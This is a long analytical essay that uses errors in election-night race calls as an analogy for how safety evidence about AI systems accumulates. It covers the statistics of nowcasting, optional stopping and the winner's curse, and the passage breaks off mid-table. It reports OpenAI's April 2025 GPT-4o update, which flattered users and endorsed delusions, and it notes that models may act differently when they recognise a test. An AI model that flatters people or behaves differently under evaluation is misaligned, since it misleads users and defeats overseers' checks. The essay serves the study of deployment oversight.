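The networks had pooled their data to save money. Philip Meyer, a journalism professor, warned in 1991 that if the consortium made a mistake, every network would make it too. He told Shepard that when the networks ran separate surveys in 1988 they got different answers, which embarrassed them but also reminded everybody how easily the surveys could be wrong. In 2000 the AP's count could have been a check on the consortium's data, but none of the networks subscribed to the wire that carried it minute by minute. At 3 a.m. Mitofsky's partner, Joe Lenski, was looking up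 the AP's totals on Yahoo.

### Arizona in 2020

Fox called Arizona for Biden at 11:20 p.m. on election night, when he was about 9 points ahead. The AP followed at 2:50 a.m., with an estimated 80% of the vote counted and Biden ahead by 5 points, according to Michigan Public's *AP Explains Calling Arizona For Biden Early, Before It Got Very Close*. NBC, ABC, CBS and CNN waited until 12 November. By then his lead had fallen to just over 10,000 votes, or 0.3 points.

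In March 2023, Nate Cohn, chief political analyst of the *New York Times*, reviewed Fox's decision. His figures, quoted in HotAir's *Nate Cohn*, show that Fox made the call with 73% of the expected vote counted, when Donald Trump needed about 61% of the remaining votes. Arnon Mishkin, the head of Fox's decision desk, said on air that Trump was likely to get about 44% of those votes, but Trump got 59%.

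Mishkin was so far off because he wrongly assumed that the uncounted mail ballots would resemble those already counted. Most of the votes counted by then were mail ballots that had arrived well before election day, and they were strongly Democratic. The uncounted votes included mail ballots returned in the last few days or dropped off at polling places. The AP made a similar assumption. In an explanation carried at the time in Arizona Public Radio's *Why AP Called Arizona for Biden*, it noted that the remaining ballots included mail votes from Maricopa County, where Biden had "performed strongly".

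But Democrats had tended to return their ballots early, while many Republicans waited. Cohn pointed this out two days after the election, in a passage that the Trump campaign's *Fox News And The AP Needs To Rescind Their Arizona Projection* (2020) reproduced. Registered Republicans outnumbered Democrats by around 20 points among people who returned ballots in the last few days, and this information was publicly available before the election. Mail ballots from a single county therefore formed two strata, early and late, and the decision desks had seen only the early one.

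Past elections were a poor guide to how late-counted votes would split in individual states in 2020. Sally Buzbee, then the AP's executive editor, said that ballots counted after election day in Arizona had been more Democratic in recent elections than they were in 2020. *Blue Shift in 2020 Election* (2021) found that votes reported after election night favoured Democrats nationally about as much as in 2016, but varied much more between states. An analyst who relied on the earlier pattern could be right about the national average and very wrong about Arizona.

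The AP also seems to have underestimated how many ballots were left, as VNS had in Florida. It reported a lead of roughly 130,000 with 2.6 million votes counted. If that was 80% of the total, 650,000 remained and Trump needed 60% of them. The final total was nearly 3.4 million, so almost 800,000 remained and he needed only about 58%.

### The survey that seemed to confirm it

Fox and the AP used VoteCast, a large survey of registered voters, while the other networks used exit polls. VoteCast put Biden 6 points ahead in Arizona overall and 10 points ahead among early voters, close to his lead in the votes counted so far. According to Cohn's source, the Fox team believed the early returns confirmed the survey. Chris Stirewalt, then Fox's political editor, later testified to Congress that "our poll in Arizona was beautiful", as Outside the Beltway's *Fox Tried to Derail the ‘Big Lie’ Before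 Going All In* reports.

The match covered only people whose votes had been counted, but Fox needed to know about the rest. The survey also showed signs that night of leaning towards Biden. It had put him 5 points ahead in North Carolina, where Trump had since taken the lead, and 7 ahead in Florida, which Trump was by then projected to win.

Other polls could not settle the matter because they leaned the same way. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (2022), a study by the American pollsters' professional association, found that national polls in the last two weeks of the campaign missed the final margin by 4.5 points on average. Even when errors towards Trump were subtracted from errors towards Biden, the average was 3.9 points in Biden's favour, so nearly all of the error ran in one direction. David Scott of the AP said that VoteCast was not the main basis for its call and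 that the agency does not use survey data to call close races. However, the survey may have made the Arizona race look less close than it was.

### A correct result and a justified call

The AP stands by its decision. Scott told NPR that he would not change the call, and that his team had been "confident that that call would hold up, and it did". Buzbee said that her analysts had expected the lead to shrink, checked every new batch of votes, and never thought Trump was winning the new votes by enough to erase it.

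Cohn concluded that Fox's call had no sound factual basis and just happened to be right. In Mediaite's *NY Times Deep Dive Concludes Fox News’ Fateful Arizona Call For Biden*, Dave Wasserman of the *Cook Political Report* compares the call to a near miss between aircraft. Two weeks after the election, Mishkin himself conceded that it was possibly "premature", though "it did land correctly".

Cohn has the stronger argument, and his reasoning also counts against the AP. By Thursday 5 November, the day after the call, Biden's lead was down to about 68,000 with some 450,000 votes left to count, according to WBUR's *Why AP Called Arizona For Biden* (2020). Trump needed about 57.6% of them, and a Republican pollster noted that Trump had won almost exactly that share of the first late batch. The AP's stated test is that the trailing candidate has no way to catch up, but Trump could still have done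 so by winning about the same share of the remaining votes.

A call is correct if the declared winner wins, and justified if the evidence available at the time, properly read, made a mistake sufficiently unlikely. One correct call is weak evidence that a desk's calls are justified. If one desk is right 99.5% of the time and another tosses a coin, a correct call is only about twice as likely to come from the first desk, while a wrong call is a hundred times as likely to come from the second.

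The size of the miss is more revealing. If Trump had won only 44% of the remaining vote, Biden would have finished about 9 points ahead, so Fox's estimate was about 9 points out. If Fox required 99.5% confidence, as NBC does, a 9-point lead would meet that standard only if the estimate's typical error were no more than about 3.6 points. A miss this large towards Biden would then occur in fewer than one call in a hundred. Fox may have been that unlucky, but its estimate was probably much less certain than it believed.

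Similarly, a developer in a staged deployment might clear an AI system on poor evidence and later find that its harm rate is within the tolerance. That would not be false clearance, but a developer that kept relying on such evidence would eventually clear a system that was not safe enough.

In 2024 the AP waited until the Saturday after the election to call Arizona. Trump then led by about 6 points, or 185,000 votes, with roughly 443,000 ballots uncounted, according to MPR News' *Why AP called Arizona for Trump* (2024). Kamala Harris needed seven in ten of the remaining ballots to catch up, a larger share than the roughly six in ten Trump had needed when the AP called the state in 2020.

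### VoteCast in 2024

The lean in the survey outlasted the pandemic election. At 5 p.m. on election day in 2024, when desks were preparing their first decisions, VoteCast had Harris ahead nationally by 2.0 points. Trump won by 1.5. AP-NORC's *Assessing AP VoteCast 2024* reports that across the races it covered, the survey understated Republican candidates by 2.3 points on average and overstated Democrats by 0.8. (It also gave too much support to minor candidates.)

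VoteCast still had the right winner in 47 of 50 states. In the other three, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, it had Harris narrowly ahead. AP-NORC points out that wherever VoteCast had the wrong winner, its error was within the margin of sampling error. But sampling error should favour each side about equally often. In AP-NORC's state-by-state results, the estimated margin was too favourable to Harris in 45 states, too favourable to Trump in four and exactly right in one. In Florida it was off by more than 8 points. A desk can allow for this lean by requiring a larger lead before calling a race for a Democrat, as Biemer had suggested for exit polls in 2001, provided the lean stays roughly the same from one election to the next.

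### What the mistakes had in common

All three calls relied on wrong assumptions about the uncounted votes. In Florida, VNS misjudged the number of absentee ballots before the evening call for Gore and the number of remaining votes before the later call for Bush. In Arizona, the decision desks misjudged who had cast the late ballots. After Florida, a panel commissioned by CNN recommended that networks stop using exit polls for calls and rely on counted votes. That might have prevented the call for Gore, but the call for Bush already relied on counted votes. Biemer wanted to keep the exit polls, state their uncertainty honestly, and adopt decision rules designed for data that keep arriving.

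Bad data are common on election night, and simple comparisons can expose them. Kenneth Goldstein, an ABC analyst, noticed the Duval County error because new votes helped the Republican candidate for the Senate and Gore at the same time, and "people don't vote like that". In 2020, according to AllSides, a data feed from the polling firm Edison Research showed 98% of Arizona's vote as counted when the true figure was 86%, which made the race look almost over.

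When sources are correlated, a mistake in one is likely to appear in the others, and their agreement makes it look well supported. Election calls still carry this risk. For the 2026 midterms, the AP and the main television networks shared a single voter survey, and many newsrooms now take their vote counts from the AP. In 2000, the AP avoided the second mistaken call because it had its own separate count.

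Pressure to be first affects how much doubt a decision desk will tolerate. David Westin, then president of ABC News, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that there is "a lot of competitive pressure" when four rivals have named the next president and you have not. Joan Konner, a member of CNN's panel, described a "speed trap" in which desks with identical data raced to interpret it. James Risser, another panel member, doubted that being first was worth anything, since hardly any viewers remember which network was. ABC later said it would ban televisions from its decision rooms so that its analysts would not see other networks' calls.

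Commercial pressure can also discourage a network from making a call. After the 2020 election, Fox's chief executive, Suzanne Scott, said that the network's ratings would have been bigger if it had not called Arizona. She had suggested making no further calls until states certified their results, which would have meant weeks of needless delay, but colleagues talked her out of it.

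## In what order does evidence about an AI system's safety arrive?

Evidence about an AI system's safety comes first from the developer's internal tests, then from the first users' sessions and ratings, and may still be arriving years later in court filings. Failures that are quick and easy to notice tend to come first. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. The developer has no timetable for this evidence. Election decision desks did have a rough one for votes, since they knew approximately where the votes they had not yet seen were and when to expect them, but those votes still led them to misjudge Florida and Arizona.

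### Early users

People who choose to try a new AI system early differ from those who try it later. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) examined the use of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's search chatbot, from April to September 2024. Simple factual lookups fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Most of this shift came from newcomers, who used the chatbot differently from the start. The habits of about 12,000 users whom the study followed individually hardly changed, so Microsoft would have learned little about later use by watching its first users for longer.

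New users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude shifted its overall use towards simpler tasks. Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because new sign-ups included more casual users. Personal matters made up 38% of conversations among people who had joined a year earlier and 44% among the newest users. Anthropic notes that its data on long-standing users exclude everyone who signed up and then left. This is a serious gap in evidence about safety, since people who had a bad experience may be among those who left.

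A developer also cannot assume that early users will be young and technical. *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant* (2026) found that older people and women were the most likely to adopt one shopping assistant. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that larger and more productive firms were the first to adopt ChatGPT's business version. Such firms may be better at catching a model's mistakes. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the individuals who adopt Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as unusually intensive users. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, so at least four in five of those active at the end of that period had not been active at the start.

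Suppose the invented assistant, which has a tolerance of 1 serious harm in 10,000 sessions, causes serious harm in 1 in 50,000 sessions with technical users and 1 in 4,000 with everyone else. If technical users account for 95% of early sessions, the overall rate is about 0.3 in 10,000, which is within the tolerance. If their share later falls to 40%, the overall rate rises to about 1.6 in 10,000, even though the rate for each group is unchanged. Clearing the assistant for the wider public based on the early rate would therefore be false clearance. Even a million early sessions would not correct the error, because they would only give a more precise rate for the wrong mix of users. The developer could reweight the results to match the later mix, but only if it had seen enough sessions from each group.

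Pre-release tests can inherit the same bias. Researchers build benchmarks from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Hicke and Tomlinson found that heavy users are over-represented in it and that many of its entries look like automated requests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began replacing GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with an updated version, and finished on Friday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, and it could also feed their anger or encourage them to act on impulse.

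OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before it launched a model update. Offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions without real users, generally had good results, but none of the tests used for launch decisions measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch checked mostly for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of real users, who seemed to like it when their ratings, preferences and usage were compared with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, though staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

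OpenAI had to decide whether a few experts' unease should outweigh favourable numbers. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Those signals were weaker evidence than they seemed. OpenAI had added a new reward to the update's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI then judged the model in the trial partly by the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to win users' approval will score well on such ratings, so the good result did little to confirm that the training had worked as intended. The networks had a similar problem in Florida, where several apparent confirmations came from one source.

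OpenAI monitored early use of the ChatGPT update over the weekend while complaints accumulated. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was endorsing even delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update had been in use for roughly five days.

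Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and flaws in personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good and the evidence is only qualitative. It planned to give some updates to volunteers first, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle changes. The new policy gives uneasy testers more influence, as Decision Desk HQ does with its doubters, but it will probably also cause some needless delays. OpenAI did not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine.

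### Harm that builds up slowly

The fault in the GPT-4o update became apparent within days because the flattery was visible in ordinary conversations. Other failures appear only after a long conversation, or months of conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly direct someone to a suicide hotline at first, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI had been training its models to handle such conversations since early 2023.

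A week-long trial cannot show how a user's relationship with a chatbot develops over six months. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) discuss a fourteen-year-old who died by suicide in 2024 after several months of conversation with a chatbot persona on Character.AI. They argue that checking each response separately cannot catch such a case, because a conversation can end in harm even if no single response breaks a rule.

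OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common signs of a crisis were among ChatGPT users. The last column below applies those rates to 700 million weekly users, slightly fewer than THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (September 2025) reported.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
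|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | about 490,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | about 1,050,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 1,050,000 |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so the rows overlap. The message figure for suicide is also broader than the user figure because it includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. The rates describe users' condition and do not show how many of them ChatGPT harmed or helped. The rates are also hard to measure. If one person in 10,000 has a condition and a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, the test will flag about ten healthy people for every sick one. OpenAI warned that small differences in method could change its estimates considerably.

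Even so, the figures suggest that a small trial would reveal little. Among 10,000 users in one week, about 15 would show signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the safeguards failed one such person in a hundred, the trial would have only about a one-in-seven chance of including any failures.

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. But OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published the following May, describes changes that raised the rate of safe responses by 50% in its long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. The company also began keeping short safety notes between conversations, because a request can seem harmless until it is read alongside what the same person wrote in an earlier conversation.

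Some failures of AI agents develop slowly. While improving a long-running model that it had paused in 2026, OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the whole sequence. Tests designed for shorter tasks had ended before these problems could develop.

### Misuse

People who want to misuse a system have to learn what it can do, get around its restrictions and, often, build a profitable scheme. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people, show how long this can take. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counted 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies on media reports. The monthly numbers stayed near zero through 2022 and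 then surged. Slow reporting is unlikely to explain the timing, since the median delay between an incident and a report has been one day since 2021.

Deepfake misuse took time to increase partly because the tools had to improve. When the researchers adjusted for media attention and the popularity of deepfake software, the increase began in March 2022, about a year earlier than in the raw numbers. Their data cannot separate the time misusers spent learning from the time programmers spent improving the software. Either way, anyone who judged deepfakes by their first five years would have seriously underestimated the next three. OpenAI had looked for misuse of GPT-2 for only nine months when it released the full model.

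### Who notices and who complains

A harm becomes evidence only if someone recognises it, connects it with the AI system and tells somebody. A person who enjoys being flattered gives the flattering response a thumbs-up. A job applicant wrongly rejected by an AI system may never learn that a computer was involved.

Public databases also leave out some of the evidence. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes that they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. News stories favour the novel and the emotive, according to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), so databases built on them are likely to miss technical failures in which nobody dies. Jiao and colleagues found the same bias in 1,331 incidents involving children. They classified 316 under sexualisation, 79 under addiction or compulsive use, and none under desensitisation. They warn against concluding that sexualisation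 is more common than addiction, because dependency develops in private and rarely produces an event anyone can report. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests treating such counts as a lower bound for most kinds of harm.

A lower bound would still be useful if it rose and fell with the true number of incidents. This can be checked for self-driving cars in California, where companies testing them must report every collision to the state within ten days. Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the incidents in the AI Incident Database. The state recorded at least one collision in every month from January 2019, but the database had no incidents in more than half of those months. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they moved together perfectly. Allowing for a two-month lag in press coverage raised it to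 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but the number of incidents in the database rose because the press was writing about Cruise. A regulator relying on press reports would have thought the danger was growing just after the cars had left the road.

### Reporting delay

Even harms that people do report take time to reach the developer. Adam Raine, a teenager, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT gave him advice and encouragement over months of conversations, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. A count of publicly known cases in June would have missed this one.

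Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with people who are ill but not yet in the statistics. *Nowcast-It* gives typical delays of several days for influenza, months for tuberculosis and years for AIDS. As a result, the most recent days always seem to have the fewest cases, and an epidemic can appear to be fading while it is still growing. A developer that plots reported harms by the date they happened will see the same false improvement just before each decision.

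Nowcasting corrects for this by estimating how many events have already happened from those reported so far. The simplest method divides the number of reports by the share that should have arrived by now. In *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*, Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a day with four reported cases. If 40% of a day's cases are normally reported that quickly, the eventual total should be about ten. They estimate the usual delays from a table with a row for each day on which cases occurred and a column for each length of delay. To measure their typical error, they rerun the method on earlier dates and compare the results with what later became known, much as decision desks replay past elections.

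Suppose a developer released an assistant 14 days ago, use has been steady, and it has received two reports of serious harm. Half of all harms reach it within 30 days, and the delays are exponential, meaning that half of those still unreported arrive in each further 30 days. A harm from the first day then has a 28% chance of being known by now, and one from today has almost none. Averaged over the fortnight, the chance is about 15%. The general formula for the known share after T days is

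1 − (1 − 2^(−T/30)) / (0.0231 × T)

where 0.0231 is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 30. Two reports divided by 0.146 give an estimate of about 14 harms, of which some 12 are outstanding.

| Days since release | Share of harms so far that the developer knows about | Estimated harms for every 2 reports |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8% | 26 |
| 14 | 15% | 14 |
| 30 | 28% | 7 |
| 90 | 58% | 3 to 4 |
| 365 | 88% | 2 to 3 |

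The estimate of 14 is very rough because it depends on only two reports. If harms occur independently, a 95% confidence interval for the expected number runs from about 2 to 50. Having no reports would not be much more reassuring, because if ten harms had occurred, there would still be about a 21% chance that the developer had heard of none of them. Simple division also doesn't work when there are no reports, since zero divided by 15% is zero, and Johnson and colleagues use a modified calculation for such cases.

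Staged deployment widens the gap between known and actual harms, because use usually grows. If use doubled every week, more of the harms would be recent, so only about 11% would be known, and two reports would suggest about 17 harms.

The distribution of the delays also matters. Abraham and colleagues found that exponential delays fitted AI incidents less well than log-normal ones, in which many reports come quickly and a few come extremely late. For self-driving cars, their fitted curve puts half of the press reports within about 17 days of the incident, but the average delay was 170 days. If the assistant's delays were spread out as widely, with the median still at 30 days, the developer would already know of about 26% of the harms after two weeks, and two reports would suggest only about eight harms. But after a year it would still be unaware of 29%, compared with 12% in the exponential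 case. In that case, a developer that assumed exponential delays would overestimate the number of harms at first and underestimate it later.

A new system has no record of delays, so its developer must borrow one from an earlier product or guess. The delays can also change. *Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing* lists public awareness of a disease among the factors that affect how quickly cases come to light, and a widely reported lawsuit could bring in complaints about old conversations in the same way. Developers also need to record the right dates. The European Commission's reporting framework separates an incident's start, end and detection, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). The EU AI Act sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting serious incidents, but these cannot shorten the time before anyone notices an incident.

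Nowcasting also covers only harms that someone will eventually report. If half of all harms are never reported, the estimate of 14 should be 28, and the developer could not tell this from its reports.

### Where the election comparison fails

A deployment has no final session, so a developer cannot know what fraction of an AI system's eventual use it has observed, and no amount of past use makes the remaining use too small to matter. An analyst following an election can at least estimate how much of the count is outstanding, because the count ends.

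Evidence about an AI system also goes out of date, whereas counted votes keep their meaning. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year, and sessions with one version are only indirect evidence about the next. The number of users and what they use the system for also change. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and more than 900 million when OpenAI published *An update on our mental health-related work* in 2026. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI observed that people were seeking deeply personal advice from ChatGPT much more than they had a year earlier, a use its tests had not prioritized.

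Misusers can change their behavior after an AI system is cleared to scale, whereas calling an election early can't change votes already cast. Wider release gives misusers more opportunities to study the safeguards and more people to target, and once one of them finds a weakness, others can copy the method. A safeguard's early record therefore comes mostly from people who have not yet learned to defeat it.

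Votes all count equally, but harms range in severity from an embarrassing reply to a death. Weighting harms by severity can account for this, but it needs a sound scale. Abraham and colleagues tried it with 75 self-driving incidents, using an existing rating of their overall impact. The number of incidents showed no clear trend. The weighted total seemed to rise slightly, but the evidence for the rise was weak. None of the incidents had been rated in the most severe class, even though the data included fatal crashes.

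Officials certify election results, so a news organization's decision desk can compare its calls with the certified results and see whether calls made with 99.5% confidence are right about that often. AI developers can almost never check their safety decisions this way. California's collision reports come close for self-driving cars, but most AI systems have no equivalent. If a developer clears an unsafe system and most of the harms go unreported, its records may look the same as those for a safe system. When a developer needlessly delays a safe system, the use that could have shown the mistake doesn't take place.

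## What goes wrong if one keeps checking and stops at a good result?

Evidence about an AI system keeps arriving, so a developer whose system has not yet been cleared can wait a week and look again. Statisticians call it optional stopping when someone decides when to stop based on the results so far. Because results fluctuate, the first good one may be due to luck. Election desks run the same risk because they recalculate after every batch of votes. In Florida in 2000, five networks called the state for George W. Bush minutes after a faulty update had inflated his lead.

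Experimenters often have good reasons to look at results early. *Early Stopping*, a textbook chapter on experiments, mentions the cost of each observation and the cruelty of keeping patients on a treatment once doctors know it is the worse of the two. Looking early is also common. *The Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests*, by Sanborn and Hills, cites a survey in which 58% of researchers admitted to collecting more data after checking whether their results were significant, and 22% admitted to stopping early because they had found what they were looking for.

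### How often a 5% test goes wrong

Suppose a researcher measures something whose true average is zero. The measurements come in equal batches, and after each batch the researcher tests whether the average differs from zero, stopping at the first significant result. Used once, the test wrongly finds a difference 5% of the time. In 1969 Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe worked out how often it goes wrong when the researcher repeats it. Sanborn and Hills reprint their figures:

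| Number of looks | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |
| Unlimited | 100% |

Ten looks at one growing set of data would produce at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 40% for ten tests on separate sets. The rate is lower because each look reuses all the earlier data and so usually gives a similar answer to the previous one.

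Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem. The average settles towards zero as the data grow, but the test also becomes more sensitive, so the chance of a false positive at any single look is still 5%. Meanwhile, the early data matter less and less. The correlation between the test statistics at two looks is the square root of the ratio of their sample sizes, which is 0.71 for looks at 100 and 200 measurements but only 0.1 for looks at 100 and 10,000. Each time the data grow a hundredfold, the researcher therefore gets an almost independent 5% chance of a false positive. A researcher who never stops collecting data and checking is certain to get one eventually, though it may take an extremely long time.

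McPherson explained this to doctors in a two-page note in 1974. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) describes his remedy: a researcher who plans ten looks can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below 1.07% at each look.

### Four chances to clear an assistant

The makers of the invented assistant, whose tolerance is 1 serious harm in 10,000 sessions, might decide to clear it as soon as the upper 95% confidence bound on its harm rate falls below the tolerance. With no harms, that takes about 30,000 sessions. It takes about 47,400 with one harm, 63,000 with two and 77,500 with three. Each of these bounds is sound if the makers chose that number of sessions in advance, but checking at all four points gives the assistant four chances to be cleared.

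A borderline assistant has a true rate just above the tolerance, so close that we can treat it as exactly 1 in 10,000. It has a 5% chance of completing 30,000 sessions without a serious harm. To pass at the second point instead, it must cause exactly one harm in the first 30,000 sessions (a 15% chance) and none in the next 17,400 (a 17.6% chance). The chance of both is 2.6%, which raises its total chance of passing to 7.6%. The later chances to pass add 1.8 and 1.4 percentage points. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for a good assistant, one with the hoped-for rate of 1 in 100,000.

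| Sessions completed | Harms allowed | Borderline assistant cleared by now | Good assistant cleared by now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 5.0% | 74% |
| 47,400 | 1 | 7.6% | 93% |
| 63,000 | 2 | 9.4% | 98% |
| 77,500 | 3 | 10.8% | 99% |

Repeated checking more than doubles the rate of false clearance, even though the makers can truthfully report a 95% bound below the tolerance whenever they stop. The good assistant's column shows why they are tempted to keep checking. A single check at 30,000 sessions would hold back a quarter of good assistants, and the extra checks clear nearly all of those. The makers could instead commit in advance to running 77,500 sessions and clearing an assistant only if at most three harms occur. That rule would also clear 99% of good assistants, and only 5% of borderline ones, but every assistant would have to wait for all 77,500 sessions.

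Repeated checking raises the chance of clearance much less for an assistant that is clearly bad. At twice the tolerance, the chance is 0.25% at the first point and rises to only 0.31% by the fourth. A few extra checks therefore mostly let through systems close to the tolerance. If the makers kept checking indefinitely, the borderline assistant's chance of clearance would approach 100%, as in the 5% test.

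### Less visible ways of trying again

A developer whose assistant fails will usually patch it and test the new version, which is desirable if the patch works. If it doesn't, the new test gives a borderline assistant another 5% chance of being cleared by luck. These chances accumulate faster than in repeated looks at one record because each test uses new sessions. Over ten useless patches, a borderline assistant would be cleared 40% of the time.

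A pass is therefore stronger evidence when patches work more often. Suppose each version needs 30,000 clean sessions to pass, and a successful patch turns a borderline assistant into a good one. If half of all patches succeed, about 94% of the versions that pass are good. If only one in twenty succeeds, more than half of the versions that pass are still borderline. Retesting on the same prepared questions weakens the evidence further, since a patch may fix the answers to those questions and little else.

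Developers can also get a second chance by excluding data. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 sessions a week, and its developers want three clean weeks. A borderline assistant manages that 5% of the time. If they run it for four weeks and may exclude one as unrepresentative, the chance rises to 14%. Their reason for excluding a week may be true, since most weeks contain a holiday, an outage or a burst of strange traffic, but people tend to look for such a reason only after a bad week.

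*The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) describes an experiment with the same ambiguity. A treatment did not do significantly better than the control group, even at the 10% level. The experimenter then added a second treatment group to the controls, explaining that nobody had expected the second treatment to work, and the result became significant at the 2% level. A reader of the results can't tell whether the experimenter had meant to combine the groups all along.

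Choosing among several measures of harm also raises the chance of a false clearance. A developer might count user complaints, alarms from an automatic classifier and the findings of expert reviewers, then rely on whichever looks best. If each of five independent measures had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a borderline assistant, the assistant would pass at least one of them 23% of the time. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Requiring the assistant to pass all five would reduce false clearances but cause more needless delay.

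### The winner's curse

Choosing the best of several versions adds a bias even when the developer tests each version only once. The version with the best score is probably good but probably also lucky, so its score tends to overstate its quality. This is called the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

Suppose a developer tests eight versions of the assistant for 30,000 sessions each, and all eight are borderline, causing an average of three serious harms in that many sessions. The best result among the eight will average fewer than one harm, and about a third of the time at least one version will cause none and pass. Testing that version for another 30,000 sessions would probably show that it passed by luck, since it would again have only a 5% chance of causing no harms.

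Leaderboards of language models show the effect on real scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined 173 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Two systems shared first place with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of the tasks and ranked the systems again, and from this they estimated that luck had added 0.9 points to the leaders' score. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated inflation ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

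Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied a case closer to a developer's daily work. They searched for better prompts for each of eleven models, then scored each model's best prompt on the same questions they had used to choose it. The scores were on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, enough in many cases to reverse the verdict on whether the tuned system beat the untuned one. These figures overstate the bias from reusing questions, because the reference value is the performance of a nearly equal mixture of the candidate prompts, which the best prompt should beat. A fairer comparison is with another method they tried, which used half the questions to choose the best prompt and the other half to score it. Reusing the questions gave scores 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this method did.

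A difference of a point or so matters a good deal when a developer compares many similar versions and needs only one to fall just inside a limit, though it matters little when one system is far ahead.

### The case that stopping rules don't matter

Many Bayesian statisticians deny that a record becomes weaker evidence because someone checked it as it accumulated. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possibility before the evidence arrives, and then updates it according to how probable the data would be if each possibility were true.

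*The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability* (Fletcher, 2023) illustrates the disagreement with fruit flies. Someone catches 12 flies, nine with white eyes and three with red, and wants to know whether the two colours are equally common. If the plan was to catch 12 flies, the p-value is about 0.07. If the plan was to continue until three red-eyed flies had turned up, it is about 0.03. The same result is therefore significant at the 5% level only under the second plan. The p-values differ because a p-value includes the probability of results that did not occur, and the plan determines which other results were possible.

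If θ is the share of white-eyed flies, the probability of the actual catch is θ⁹(1 − θ)³ multiplied by 220 under the first plan and by 55 under the second. The multiplier cancels when one takes the ratio of the probabilities for two values of θ. According to the likelihood principle, all the evidence in the data lies in such comparisons, so the plan for stopping is irrelevant. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage concluded that researchers may collect data until they have proved their point or run out of time, money or patience.

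The assistant shows what is right about this. Imagine 1,000 good assistants and 1,000 borderline ones, all going through the four checks:

| Record at clearance | Good assistants cleared | Borderline assistants cleared | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm in 30,000 sessions | 741 | 50 | 15 to 1 |
| One in 47,400 | 186 | 26 | 7 to 1 |
| Two in 63,000 | 52 | 18 | 3 to 1 |
| Three in 77,500 | 15 | 14 | about 1 to 1 |

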